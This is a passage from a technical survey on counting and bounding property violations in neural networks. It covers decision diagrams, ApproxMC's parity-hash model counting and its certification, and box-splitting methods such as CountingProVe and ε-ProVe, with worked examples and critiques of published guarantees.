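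For the regions in the table, checking every image would be better than using either tool. A processor that handles 64 binary values per instruction could run this network on all four million images in a few seconds and get the same exact count. The diagrams for these regions save little, since they have about one node for every two to seven images.

Diagrams have a clearer advantage on the largest network. With up to five changed pixels, its region contains about 2.4 trillion images, and building the diagram took 12 minutes on one worker, far less time than checking each image on the same hardware. The network is also more robust, which keeps the diagrams small. For three of the images, no change of up to four pixels affected the answer, so each diagram described only the region and covered 15.7 billion images with 3,901 nodes.

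Once a diagram is built, it takes little extra computation to find which wrong class the adversarial images fall into, or how many pixels can change before one appears. For seven of ten test images, flipping a single well-chosen pixel changed the 75% network's classification.

Exact counts can also be used to check an approximate counter. The 2021 paper reported that NPAQ had broken its guarantee. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of estimates should fall within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count, but only 89 of 115 (77%) did. The two tools were probably counting different things. BDD4BNN counted images that the network assigned to a class other than the correct digit, while NPAQ counted images that the network classified differently from the original image. If the network misclassifies the original, images that get the same wrong label count for BDD4BNN but not for NPAQ, so one count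 can be large when the other is small. Zhang and colleagues adopted NPAQ's definition in 2023, and all 294 estimates then lay within 20% of the exact count, much closer than the guarantee requires.

Converting between clauses and diagrams did not help. Building diagrams from NPAQ's clauses timed out in all 12 tests, so it matters that the diagram builder can use the network's layers. Converting finished diagrams into clauses removed the helper variables but produced up to 69 million clauses, and the approximate counter was slower on these than on NPAQ's formula in all but the smallest cases.

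### The real-valued network behind a binarized one

Engineers often use a binarized network in place of one with real-valued weights because it takes less computation. An exact count for the binarized network does not give even an approximate count for the real-valued one.

Suppose a neuron has inputs of +1 or −1 and outputs +1 when 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·x3 ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise. The first input alone decides the output. Binarizing the neuron by replacing each weight with its sign changes the condition to x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 0, which is a majority vote. If x2 and x3 are fixed at +1 and an output of −1 is a violation, the real-valued neuron violates the property on one of the two inputs (x1 = −1) and the binarized neuron on neither. If instead x1 is fixed at −1 and an output of +1 is a violation, the real-valued neuron never violates the property, but the binarized neuron does on one of the four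 inputs. A count of zero for either neuron therefore does not guarantee a count of zero for the other.

In a full network, such differences in one layer change the inputs of the next. Zhang and colleagues note that quantised networks may not keep the properties of their real-valued originals, and that verifying the wrong version can produce both false alarms and missed violations. The tests above also count only black-and-white images, most of them with 100 pixels, whereas a typical real-valued digit classifier takes 784 greyscale pixels, so these counts do not apply to any region of that classifier's inputs.

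The count is exact for a device that runs the binarized network itself. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* presents this exactness as a reason to deploy such networks. It argues that rounding errors deprive exact verifiers for real-valued networks of any correctness guarantee, and it reports that binarized networks are comparably robust. The device should compare whole numbers with the thresholds from the formula. If it instead computes batch normalisation in floating-point arithmetic, a neuron whose unrounded threshold is extremely close to a whole number could behave differently from its constraint.

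## Approximate counting with random hash constraints

When a decision diagram grows too large to build, a tool can still estimate the count from a small random part of the solutions. ApproxMC, the counter that NPAQ runs on its formulas, puts the idea behind Stockmeyer's theorem into practice. It adds random constraints to a formula until a SAT solver can list every remaining solution, then multiplies the number listed by the factor by which the constraints shrank the solution set. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013), in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, presented the method as the first with an (ε, δ) guarantee to handle formulas in clause form with tens of thousands of variables.

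### Halving a set of solutions

A parity constraint selects some of the variables and specifies whether an odd or an even number of them must be true. For example, x1 ⊕ x3 = 1, where ⊕ means "exclusive or" (XOR), requires an odd number of x1 and x3 to be true, and x1 ⊕ x3 = 0 requires an even number. ApproxMC draws each constraint at random by flipping a fair coin for every variable to decide whether to select it, and one more coin to choose between odd and even.

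The example formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) has the models 111, 101, 011 and 010, where 1 stands for true. If the coins select x2 and x3, the odd version keeps 101 and 010, and the even version keeps the other two. If the coins select only x2, the odd version keeps three models and the even version keeps one. For any selection, every model satisfies exactly one of the two versions, so together they keep four models. The last coin chooses between the versions, so the average number of models kept is two.

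A random parity constraint keeps half of any set on average, so m independent constraints leave N/2ᵐ of a formula's N solutions on average. Together, the constraints act as a hash function that sorts the solutions into 2ᵐ cells, and ApproxMC counts the solutions in one random cell.

For example, suppose a network violates a property on 1,000,000 inputs. Fourteen constraints divide the input space into 16,384 cells, which hold about 61 violations each on average. If the solver finds 58 violations in the cell it searches, the estimate is 58 × 16,384 = 950,272, which is about 5% too low.

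### The algorithm

The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. With these, the current version of ApproxMC works as follows:

1. Ask the SAT solver for up to 73 solutions. If there are fewer than 73, return their exact number and stop.
2. Draw a random sequence of parity constraints, and find the smallest m for which the formula and the first m constraints together have fewer than 73 solutions.
3. Multiply the number of solutions left by 2ᵐ. This is the estimate for one round.
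4. Run nine rounds with fresh random constraints, and return the median of the nine estimates.

To list solutions, the solver finds one, adds a clause that excludes it, and searches again. It stops when it has found 73 solutions or proved that no more exist. With NPAQ's formulas, both the parity constraints and the excluding clauses contain only the network's input variables, so the result is a projected count.

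Step 1 is useful for verification because very small counts, including zero, are exact. Their correctness depends on the solver but not on chance.

The threshold of 73 comes from ε. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, give the formula

threshold = 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²

which is about 72 for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1.

The original version increased the number of constraints, m, by one at a time and drew a new set for each attempt. The current version keeps the earlier constraints when it adds new ones, so the number of solutions never increases as m grows. This allows a binary search for m, which takes about seven steps for 100 inputs. The solver can also reuse what it learned in earlier steps.

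### Why the estimate is usually close

The average cell size, N/2ᵐ, would be of little use if the cells varied greatly in size. The proof that they do not relies on pairwise independence, which means that for any two different solutions, whether one satisfies a random parity constraint gives no information about whether the other does.

To see why, take a variable that is true in solution A and false in solution B, and flip its coin last. Selecting the variable switches A between odd and even but does not affect B. So once all the other coins have been flipped, B's result is settled, while A's is still equally likely to go either way.

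Let X be the number of solutions in the chosen cell and μ = N/2ᵐ its mean. X is a sum of N values, one per solution, each equal to 1 with probability 2⁻ᵐ and 0 otherwise. The variances of pairwise independent values add up, so

Var(X) = N · 2⁻ᵐ · (1 − 2⁻ᵐ) ≤ μ

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that a random quantity lies far from its mean. For any distance t, it gives

P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ Var(X)/t² ≤ μ/t²

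Stronger results such as Hoeffding's bound do not apply, because larger groups of solutions are not independent. For example, if three of the assignments 00, 01, 10 and 11 satisfy a parity constraint, the fourth does too.

With 1,000,000 violations and ε = 0.8, acceptable estimates lie between 555,556 and 1,800,000. After 14 constraints, 33 remaining solutions would give an estimate of 540,672, which is too low, but 34 would give an acceptable one. A count of 33 or fewer is at least 28 below the mean of 61, so its probability is at most 61/28², or 7.8%.

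A round does not always stop at 14 constraints, so the proof must also cover the other stopping points. A round can fail only if one of the events in the table happens. The last column gives the bounds that Tan and colleagues prove for the corresponding events, whatever the true count is.

| Constraints | Average number of solutions left | Number left that can spoil the estimate | Bound for 1,000,000 violations | Bound for any count |
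|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 244.1 | 72 or fewer | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 122.1 | 67 or fewer | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 14 | 61.0 | 33 or fewer | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| 15 | 30.5 | 16 or fewer, or 55 or more | 14.5% | 20.3% |
| Total | | | 27.1% | 36.0% |

The row for 12 constraints covers rounds that stop much too early. If 72 or fewer solutions remain at that point, the estimate is at most 72 × 4,096 = 294,912. A round reaches 15 constraints only if at least 73 solutions remain after 14.

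A single round can therefore fail with a probability of up to 36%, which is too high. The median of nine rounds can be wrong only if at least five of them fail. If each round fails independently with probability 36%, this happens with probability 18.9%, which is below the required 20%. The algorithm uses nine rounds because seven would give 21.7%. In the example with 1,000,000 violations, each round fails with probability at most 27.1%, so the median is wrong with probability at most 6.7%.

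### What a factor of 1.8 allows

With ε = 0.8, the estimate can be off by a factor of up to 1.8 in either direction. If ApproxMC returns 950,272, the true count lies between about 528,000 and 1,710,000 with at least 80% confidence.

The upper end of this range is 3.24 times the lower end, so the guarantee shows that one network has more violations than another only if its reported count is more than 3.24 times the other's. Even then, both guarantees must hold, which has a probability of at least 60%.

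Actual errors are much smaller. In the example, the number of solutions in a cell has a standard deviation of at most 7.8 around a mean of 61, or 13%, and taking the median reduces the error further. Chakraborty and colleagues compared ApproxMC with an exact counter on 95 formulas at ε = 0.75. Every estimate was within the permitted factor of 1.75. The errors added up to 3.3% of the combined count, though this figure mostly reflects the formulas with the largest counts. The estimates that Zhang and colleagues checked against decision diagrams were all within 20% of the exact count.

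A tighter guarantee takes much longer to compute. Baluta and colleagues reran three fairness formulas with ε = 0.1 instead of 0.8. The runs took between 11 and 26 times as long, roughly in line with the 18-fold increase in the threshold, and the estimates changed by less than 10%. Lowering δ adds less time, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. When δ was lowered from 0.2 to 0.01, two of the formulas took nearly five times as long and the third ran out of time.

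If only the order of magnitude matters, one solver call can be enough to test the count against a threshold. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) uses this kind of test for optimisation problems. It adds a fixed number of random parity constraints and checks whether any solution remains. With 14 constraints, the answer is, with probability at least 84%, "yes" if the formula has 131,072 solutions or more and "no" if it has 2,048 or fewer. Between these numbers, the test gives no such guarantee.

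### Long and short parity constraints

Most of the running time goes into the solver calls, and parity constraints make those calls hard. A random constraint over n variables contains n/2 of them on average. A parity constraint over k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses to express, because each clause rules out only one combination with the wrong parity. For 50 variables, that is about 560 trillion clauses. Helper variables reduce the number of clauses, but the solver still cannot infer anything from the constraint until it has assigned all but one of the 50 variables.

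ApproxMC uses CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver that stores parity constraints directly and combines them by Gaussian elimination. Adding two constraints cancels the variables they share. For example, x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ x3 = 1 and x2 ⊕ x3 = 0 together give x1 = 1. Solvers still slow down as the constraints get longer, so researchers have looked for ways to shorten them.

One way to shorten the hash constraints is to select variables only from an independent support, a set of variables whose values determine all the others. Two different solutions must differ somewhere in the support, so the argument for pairwise independence still holds. *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015) describes this technique, which can keep all the variables added by a translation into clauses out of the constraints. NPAQ gets a similar benefit by projecting onto the network's inputs. For its formula with 718,000 variables,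 constraints over all the variables would contain about 359,000 each, while constraints over the 100 inputs contain about 50.

Other formulas do not come with such a set. *Arjun* (2021) presents a tool that finds an independent support automatically. With it, ApproxMC counted 1,596 of 1,896 benchmark formulas, 387 more than without it. Yang and colleagues turned the tool off for binarized networks because it performed poorly on them. The input pixels probably rarely determine one another, so the tool can remove few of them.

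The other way is to select each variable with a probability p below 1/2, which gives sparse constraints. The average is still N/2ᵐ, because the odd-or-even coin alone guarantees it. But similar solutions are no longer independent. Two solutions that differ in w variables get the same result from a constraint with probability

1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2p)ʷ

If each constraint includes each variable with probability p = 1/2, any two distinct solutions get the same result from a constraint half the time, so they share a cell after 14 constraints with probability 1 in 16,384. With p = 0.1, two solutions that differ in a single variable get the same result 90% of the time and share a cell after 14 constraints with probability 23%. Clusters of similar solutions therefore tend to stay together, which makes some cells much fuller than others and weakens the bound from Chebyshev's inequality. Robustness questions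 produce such clusters. For instance, if at most five pixels may change, any two violating images differ in at most ten.

Earlier sparse designs had lost the approximation guarantee in practice. Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, keep it by bounding how many similar pairs a set of a given size can contain. The bound shows that later constraints can be sparser than earlier ones. The probability of including each variable in the i-th constraint can fall roughly in proportion to (log i)/i. Their counter, ApproxMC5, ran significantly faster than its predecessor on a set of 1,893 benchmarks.

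More recent work analyzes individual hash functions instead of averaging over all of them. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) proves that the variance of one hash depends on how evenly its parity constraints, and all sums of those constraints, split the solutions. In the formula with four solutions, selecting x1 always leaves two, so this hash has no variance, while selecting x2 leaves three or one. A counter that could find constraints that split the solutions evenly might therefore make smaller errors without longer constraints. The paper's experiments use circuits and ApproxMC's benchmark formulas.

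### NPAQ in 2019

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 1,056 formulas from 84 binarized networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. The networks classified either handwritten digits shrunk to 100 black-and-white pixels or census records with 66 binary features. The formulas encoded robustness, trojan and fairness properties, and the largest had about 3.5 million variables. NPAQ took at most a minute to build each formula. Counting, which ran on one processor core with 4 gigabytes of memory, took far longer. NPAQ solved 1,025 formulas (97.1%) within the 24-hour limit, and the second 12 hours added only 3.9 percentage points.

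Network depth hindered counting more than the number of solutions did. Of the 31 formulas that timed out, 27 came from the deepest architecture, which had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. Baluta and colleagues found no significant link between running time and the share of inputs that satisfied the property.

This gives hashing an advantage over random sampling, which needs more samples as violations get rarer. Suppose one input in a billion violates a property and there are 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, as in the trojan tests. By Chebyshev's inequality, sampling needs about 25 billion inputs to estimate the number of violations within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence. ApproxMC needs about 60 parity constraints, compared with about 90 if every input were a violation. The solver is not guaranteed to finish, but rarity alone does not make the method fail.

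The formulas Baluta and colleagues tested did not show this advantage. In their main robustness test, the average share of misclassified images was above 10% for every network and perturbation size. At a rate of 10%, 228 random images are enough for the same factor and confidence. In the three fairness formulas they reran with different settings, the property held for at least 0.1% of the 2⁶⁶ combinations of features, so about 20,000 random records would have been enough.

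### Neurons inside the solver

The solver in Yang and colleagues' approximate counter stores each neuron directly as a cardinality constraint instead of in clauses. They tested it on the 960 robustness formulas from Baluta and colleagues' set, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds instead of 24 hours. They also set the counter to produce a certificate, a record of the run that a separate program can check.

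| Counter | How it stores neurons | Formulas counted | Counted and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak (exact) | clauses | 424 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC | clauses | 770 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC-PB | linear constraints on 0/1 variables | 816 | no certificates |
| ApproxMC-BNN | directly | 868 | no certificates |
| ApproxMCCert | clauses | 663 | 41 (4%) |
| ApproxMCCert-BNN | directly | 832 | 827 (86%) |

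Counting and checking were 218 times faster on average with neurons stored directly than with the clause-based version, on the formulas that both certifying counters completed. That average covers at most 41 formulas, because the clause-based version certified no more than that.

Storing neurons directly helps mainly by shrinking the certificates, which list a value for every variable in each solution found in every round. For the formula with 718,000 variables, nine rounds of up to 145 solutions come to roughly a billion values. Without the helper variables, each solution takes only a few hundred values.

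Speed and reliability improved greatly, but on the same small networks as in 2019. The region around an image contains at most 75 million images in these tests, so checking every image would again be faster, taking roughly a minute on one processor core for the largest network. The best certifying counter left 133 formulas uncertified after 5,000 seconds each. This comparison did not include the 96 trojan and fairness formulas, whose input spaces are far too large to enumerate.

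### Certified modulo randomness

A certificate can completely settle a yes-or-no question, but a correct approximate counting program can still return a bad estimate if it draws unlucky random constraints. Tan and colleagues deal with this by splitting the argument into two parts.

The first part is a general proof, which they had to complete only once. Using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, they showed that ApproxMC's estimate meets the (ε, δ) guarantee if its random bits are fair and independent. The other part is a check of each run. A trusted source generates the random bits and gives the same bits to the counter and to the checker, so both work with the same parity constraints. For each round, the checker then confirms that

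- with m − 1 constraints, the formula has at least 73 different solutions, which the certificate lists
- with m constraints, every listed solution is genuine, and there are fewer than 73 of them
- no further solution exists with m constraints, for which the solver must supply a proof.

The first two checks only require substituting values into the formula. The last needs a proof of unsatisfiability, which a separate checker goes through step by step. Tan and colleagues verified this checker down to its machine code. With δ = 0.2 there are only nine such proofs, one per round, however many solver calls the counter made while searching for m.

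"Certified modulo randomness" therefore means that the reported number is what ApproxMC should return for those random bits, even if it is far from the true count. Tan and colleagues give the example of a formula with 180 solutions and a valid certificate for the answer 184. With δ = 0.2, each certified count still has up to a 20% chance of being wrong by more than a factor of 1.8, so the guarantee would permit about 165 such errors among the 827 certified counts.

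The guarantee also depends on the source of the random bits. Someone who reran the counter with new bits until the count looked good could get a valid certificate for a misleading number. The check starts from the finished formula, so it would not detect a mistake in translating the trained network into constraints.

### Errors that the certificates exposed

Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver when they ran benchmarks through the certification tools. If a neuron's output is false, fewer than k of its n literals are true, so at least n − k + 1 of the negated literals are true. The solver switched to this negated form but did not update its record of which literals to watch. As a result, it miscounted the true and unassigned literals and drew false conclusions about other variables. Such an error can make a solver miss solutions or wrongly decide that none remain, and it was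 hard to detect with conventional testing.

The earlier work on ordinary formulas had exposed a different bug in how CryptoMiniSat handled parity constraints. Tan and colleagues also found that ApproxMC drew slightly biased random bits and could loop forever on certain random seeds. One step in the published proof needed the unstated condition ε ≤ 1. Users had not reported any of these problems, and the developers have since corrected them.

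Certification takes extra time, mostly to check the certificates. On 1,896 general benchmark formulas, producing certificates added little to the counting time, and the counter finished 1,202 formulas, compared with 1,211 without certificates. Checking took 4.6 times as long as counting on average, and the checker certified 84.7% of the 1,202 within the same time and memory limits. For binarized networks with neurons stored directly, the checker certified 827 of the 832 counts that finished.

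## Splitting the input region of a ReLU network into safe and unsafe boxes

Decision diagrams and ApproxMC need binary inputs. ReLU networks usually take real numbers, so researchers have counted their violations by cutting the input region into boxes and checking each box separately. Marzari and colleagues call counting the violating grid points #DNN-Verification (DNN stands for deep neural network). The problem is #P-complete, but their exact algorithm is short and works with any complete verifier.

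### An exact count from yes-or-no answers

For each box, starting with the whole region, the algorithm does the following:

1. Ask the verifier for a violating input. If there is none, the box is safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, ask the verifier for a safe input, by replacing the violation condition Q with its negation. If there is none, every input in the box is a violation, and the box adds its full size.
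3. If both kinds of input exist, cut the box in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

In the running example, an input in the unit square violates the property when y ≥ 1/2. Each box includes its left and lower edges, and includes its right and upper edges only where they lie on the edge of the square. The whole square contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so the algorithm cuts it at x1 = 1/2. The left half is safe, because the first neuron's output stays below 1/2 there. The algorithm then cuts the right half at x2 = 1/2, and the lower part is safe for the same reason.

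Two more rounds of cuts divide the remaining quarter into four boxes with sides of 1/4. Two of them are safe. In the box where both inputs are at least 3/4, every input violates the property. The fourth box, with x1 between 1/2 and 3/4 and x2 at least 3/4, contains both safe and violating inputs, so it remains undecided. So far the algorithm has examined 11 boxes with 18 verifier calls. The violation rate is at least 4/64, the area of the violating box, and at most 8/64, the combined area of the violating and undecided boxes.

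The line x1 + x2 = 3/2 runs through the undecided box from corner to corner. Cutting the box into four gives one safe box, one violating box and two undecided ones, and every later undecided box splits the same way.

| Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Violation rate lies between | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 4/64 and 8/64 | 4/64 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 5/64 and 7/64 | 2/64 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 5.5/64 and 6.5/64 | 1/64 |
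| 1/1024 | 256 | 5.992/64 and 6.008/64 | 1/4096 |

Halving the sides of the boxes halves the gap, but the gap never reaches zero because some boxes always cross the slanted line and so contain both safe and violating inputs. On a continuous region, the algorithm therefore runs forever on this network and on nearly every other ReLU network, since their boundaries are rarely parallel to the axes.

Verifiers normally work on closed boxes, which include all their edges. With closed boxes of side 1/4, three safe boxes would touch the violation set at a corner or along an edge and so count as undecided, which would raise the upper end from 8/64 to 20/64.

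The algorithm stops on a finite grid because a box with a single grid point cannot contain both safe and unsafe grid points. On the 101×101 grid, it counts 1,001 violating points, the same as before. The verifier may still report a violation that lies between grid points, but the count stays correct if the algorithm keeps splitting the box until one grid point is left and then runs the network on that point.

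With d inputs and boxes of side h, the boundary between the safe and unsafe regions typically passes through about (1/h)^(d−1) boxes, so the number of verifier calls grows exponentially with d. For h = 1/1024, the boundary passes through about a thousand boxes with two inputs and about a trillion with five, and each box takes two verifier calls.

Marzari and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on the unit box. For three networks with two inputs, the exact count took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours. For all four networks with five or ten inputs, the count had not finished after 24 hours.

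Even the successful counts were slower than running the network on every grid point. At three decimal places, a grid over two inputs has 1,002,001 points, and a computer can run a network of this size on all of them in about a second. With five inputs, the grid has about 10¹⁵ points, which is too many to check this way.

### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, the approximate method from the same paper, follows one random path through the tree of boxes instead of exploring all of it. It adapts a technique for logical formulas by Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2007), in *From Sampling to Model Counting*, which turns samples of unknown quality into guaranteed bounds on a model count. One run of CountingProVe works as follows:

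1. Sample violating inputs from the current box and find their median along one input. The runs cycle through the inputs.
2. Cut the box at the median, so that about half of the sampled violations fall on each side.
3. Flip a fair coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly.
5. Multiply this count by 2^(s−β) and divide by the number of inputs in the whole region. This gives the run's estimate of the violation rate.

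The factor 2^s compensates for the discarded halves, and the tolerance β > 0 slightly reduces the result. The algorithm runs t times and returns the smallest estimate as a lower bound.

In the running example, the line x1 = 13/16 splits the violation set into two parts, each with area 3/64. If the algorithm cuts there, doubling the violation area on whichever side the coin selects gives the correct rate of 3/32, or 9.375%. With β = 0.02, the estimate is 9.25%.

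### Why the lower bound is valid

Take any violating input. At each cut it lies on one side, and the coin keeps that side with probability 1/2, wherever the cut is. The input therefore reaches the final box with probability 2^(−s). If the region has N inputs, of which V are violations, the final box contains V·2^(−s) violations on average. The average estimate is then

2^(s−β) · V · 2^(−s) / N = 2^(−β) · V/N

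which is the true rate multiplied by 2^(−β).

Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative is at least a with probability at most its average divided by a. If we set a to the true rate, a single run overestimates the rate with probability at most 2^(−β). For β = 0.02, this bound is 98.6%, so one run gives almost no guarantee. But the smallest of t independent estimates is too high only if all of them are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this bound is 2^(−7), or 0.78%.

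The proof makes no assumption about where the cuts fall, so a bad cut cannot make the bound invalid, but it can make it useless. Suppose the algorithm cuts the running example at x1 = 1/2 instead of 13/16 and then counts exactly. All violations except the corner (1/2, 1) lie inside the right half, so the estimate is 0 if the coin selects the left half and 18.5% if it selects the right. The average is still 9.25%, as the proof requires. Over 350 runs, though, the smallest estimate is practically certain to be 0, which is a correct lower bound for any network.

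Smaller imbalances add up over many cuts. Marzari and colleagues used 45 cuts per run for networks with five or more inputs. If every cut splits the violations 49 to 51, a run's estimate varies by about 13%, and the smallest of 350 such estimates is typically a third too low.

Much of this loss comes from taking the minimum. In *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012) used the same inequality to bound probabilities in statistical models. They warn that the minimum tends to fall as the number of samples grows, unless the estimates vary very little. One of their remedies is to replace each estimate with the average of several independent ones. The average varies less and has the same mean, so Markov's inequality still applies. With the bad cut at x1 = 1/2, averaging ten estimates reduces the chance of getting 0 from 1/2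 to 1/1,024.

### The upper bound and the width of the interval

The upper bound is 100% minus a lower bound on the safe rate, which CountingProVe computes in the same way. Either bound can fail, so the guarantee that both hold is 98.4%, not the 99% that Marzari and colleagues claim. Assuming that the two computations are independent also gives 98.4% (0.9922²). Increasing the number of runs per bound from 350 to 383 is enough to guarantee 99%.

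The tolerance β also limits how narrow the interval can be. With perfectly even cuts, both the violation rate and the safe rate come out too low by the factor 2^(−β). The two rates add up to 1, so the interval has a width of exactly 1 − 2^(−β), whatever the true rate is. The paper's tests on a network with a true rate of 55.22% come close to this:

| β | Runs per side | Width with even cuts (points) | Reported interval | Reported width (points) | Time |
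|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 1.4 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.4 | 34 minutes |
| 0.1 | 70 | 6.7 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 7.8 | 8 minutes |
| 1.5 | 5 | 64.6 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 65.0 | 32 seconds |

With the main settings, the upper bound is therefore at least about 1.4%, even for a network without any violations. Marzari and colleagues ran CountingProVe on five ACAS Xu networks for property φ3, which all five satisfy. The lower bounds were correctly 0%, but the upper bounds ranged from 2.26% to 2.88%. The method can show that violations are rare only with a much smaller β, which requires proportionally more runs.

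### Does CountingProVe run in polynomial time?

Marzari and colleagues argue that if every cut removes at least a fixed fraction of the box, about log N cuts leave a box of constant size, which even an exponential-time verifier can handle quickly. They call N the "size of the instance", but the argument works only if N is the number of grid points. Log N then grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the number of decimal places, so the number of cuts is modest.

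Cutting at the median of the violations does not satisfy the condition. If all violations have x1 above 0.99, so does the median, and the left side contains more than 99% of the box.

A weaker version of the claim holds without the condition. Each grid point, safe or unsafe, remains in the box after s cuts with probability 2^(−s), so the final box contains N/2^s points on average, wherever the cuts are made. For a network with five inputs and 10¹⁵ grid points, 45 cuts leave about 28 points on average, and the algorithm can run the network on each. If the algorithm also limits the number of samples it draws before each cut, its *expected* running time is polynomial.

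This does not conflict with the #P-completeness of exact counting, because the guarantee covers the direction of the error but not its size, so a fast program that always prints "at least 0%" would also satisfy it by never overestimating.

### CountingProVe compared with plain sampling

CountingProVe returned intervals for all the networks on which the exact count timed out. It took about two hours for each small test network with five inputs and five hours for the one with ten.

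A later paper by Marzari and colleagues lists safe rates for the same ACAS Xu networks, estimated from a million random inputs each, which allows a comparison missing from the original paper. For network 2.7, the estimated safe rate was 97.35%, which gives a violation rate of 2.65%, and the computation took half a second. By Hoeffding's bound, the true violation rate lies between 2.49% and 2.81% with 99% confidence, an interval about nine times narrower than CountingProVe's 2.35% to 5.22%.

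The two methods agree on all 33 networks that appear in both papers, as each sampled violation rate lies inside CountingProVe's interval. The sampled rates are usually close to the lower end, and the upper end is more than 2 percentage points too high. The sampled rates are also precise enough to distinguish many of the networks. For example, network 4.9 has a rate of about 0.15%, far below network 2.7's.

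The exact counts also differ slightly between the two papers. For the three networks with two inputs, the later paper reports safe rates of 79.1%, 44.46% and 31.72%, with the same running times as the original. The violation rates in the original paper correspond to safe rates of 79.22%, 44.78% and 31.95%. Exact counts of the same set on the same grid should be identical, so either at least one set of figures is not exact or the papers used different grids.

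### ε-ProVe: finding the safe boxes

Sampling estimates how large the violation set is but not where it lies. Engineers need the location to block unsafe actions at runtime or to retrain the network on inputs it handles badly. Marzari and colleagues therefore defined AllDNN-Verification, the problem of listing all safe inputs or, equivalently, all violating ones. It is at least as hard as counting, because a complete list also gives the count.

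The tool ε-ProVe uses the box-splitting algorithm but replaces the two verifier calls with random sampling. It draws n inputs from a box and runs the network on them. If all n are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all n violate the property, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in two. It stops cutting when the boxes reach a minimum side length ε, and leaves any that are still mixed out of both the safe and unsafe lists.

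The number of samples comes from Wilks's bound on tolerance limits, which gives confidence 1 − Rⁿ for a single box. For m boxes with independent samples, all the labels are therefore right with probability at least (1 − Rⁿ)^m, where "right" allows a share 1 − R of exceptions in each box. Requiring this probability to be at least α gives

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

With α = 99.9% and R = 99.5%, one box needs 1,379 samples and 10,000 boxes need 3,216. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

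They take m to be the number of boxes the tool returns. It should be the number of boxes the tool tests, because each mixed box that the tool cut could also have passed its test by chance. In the experiments, the tool cut a box at most 18 times in succession, which allows up to 524,287 tests. About 4,000 samples per box would be enough even for that many tests, so the problem is easy to fix.

With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of each box returned as safe is actually safe, but any of these boxes may still contain violations. A box in which one input in 10,000 violates the property passes the test about 70% of the time.

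Marzari and colleagues checked the guarantee by running an exact counter on each of the 252 boxes that the tool returned for one network with two inputs. Only two boxes contained violations, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. The paper gives the permitted maximum as 0.05%, but R = 99.5% permits 0.5%, so the higher rate was about a tenth of the limit.

The paper also gives a lower bound on how much of the safe set ε-ProVe finds. If the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are all at least kε, with k at least 3, the tool finds at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 20 and d = 5, that is 59%.

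The experiments do not meet two conditions of this second guarantee. First, R must exceed 1 − ε^d, where ε^d is the volume of the smallest box as a fraction of the region. After 18 halvings, that fraction is 1/262,144, so R would have to be above 99.9996%, and each box would need millions of samples. With R = 99.5%, the guarantee covers at most seven successive halvings. Second, the safe set must consist of finitely many boxes, and this condition fails whenever a boundary is slanted, as in the running example.

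In practice, ε-ProVe still found most of the safe region:

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share of the region in safe boxes | Safe share by sampling | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation, network 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 61 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.7, φ2 | 5 | 2,165 | 95.69% | 97.35% | 24 s |
| ACAS Xu 4.9, φ2 | 5 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% | 4 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3, φ2 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

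The boxes also give a bound on the violation rate. For network 2.7, the safe boxes cover 95.69% of the region, and at least 99.5% of that part is safe, so the violation rate is at most 4.8%. CountingProVe took four hours to compute an upper bound of 5.22%.

For network 3.3, ε-ProVe classified the whole region as safe after one round of 3,500 samples. This alone shows only that at least 99.5% of the region is safe. Marzari and colleagues used VeriNet, a formal verifier, to confirm that the region contains no violations.

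The number of boxes depends heavily on where the tool cuts. For network 2.1, the best rule was to cut at the input and position that most clearly separated the safe samples from the violating ones, which produced 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds. Cutting a randomly chosen input at the median of its safe samples produced 22,853 boxes and took more than four minutes.

### RF-ProVe: fewer, overlapping boxes

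Thousands of small boxes are hard to interpret, and storing them can exhaust a computer's memory. Marzari and colleagues addressed this with RF-ProVe, which lets the boxes overlap. It uses the network to label 20,000 random inputs, then trains a random forest on them. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data, and each tree cuts the region into boxes. RF-ProVe collects the boxes in which all the training inputs have the desired output, tests them with new samples and discards any box that fails.

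The comparison used Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task, with a target of covering 90% of the inputs that lead to a chosen output. PREMAP, the third tool, uses linear bounds on the network's output, so every input in its boxes leads to the chosen output.

| Tool | Boxes | Share of the target set covered | Wrong inputs in the boxes | Time |
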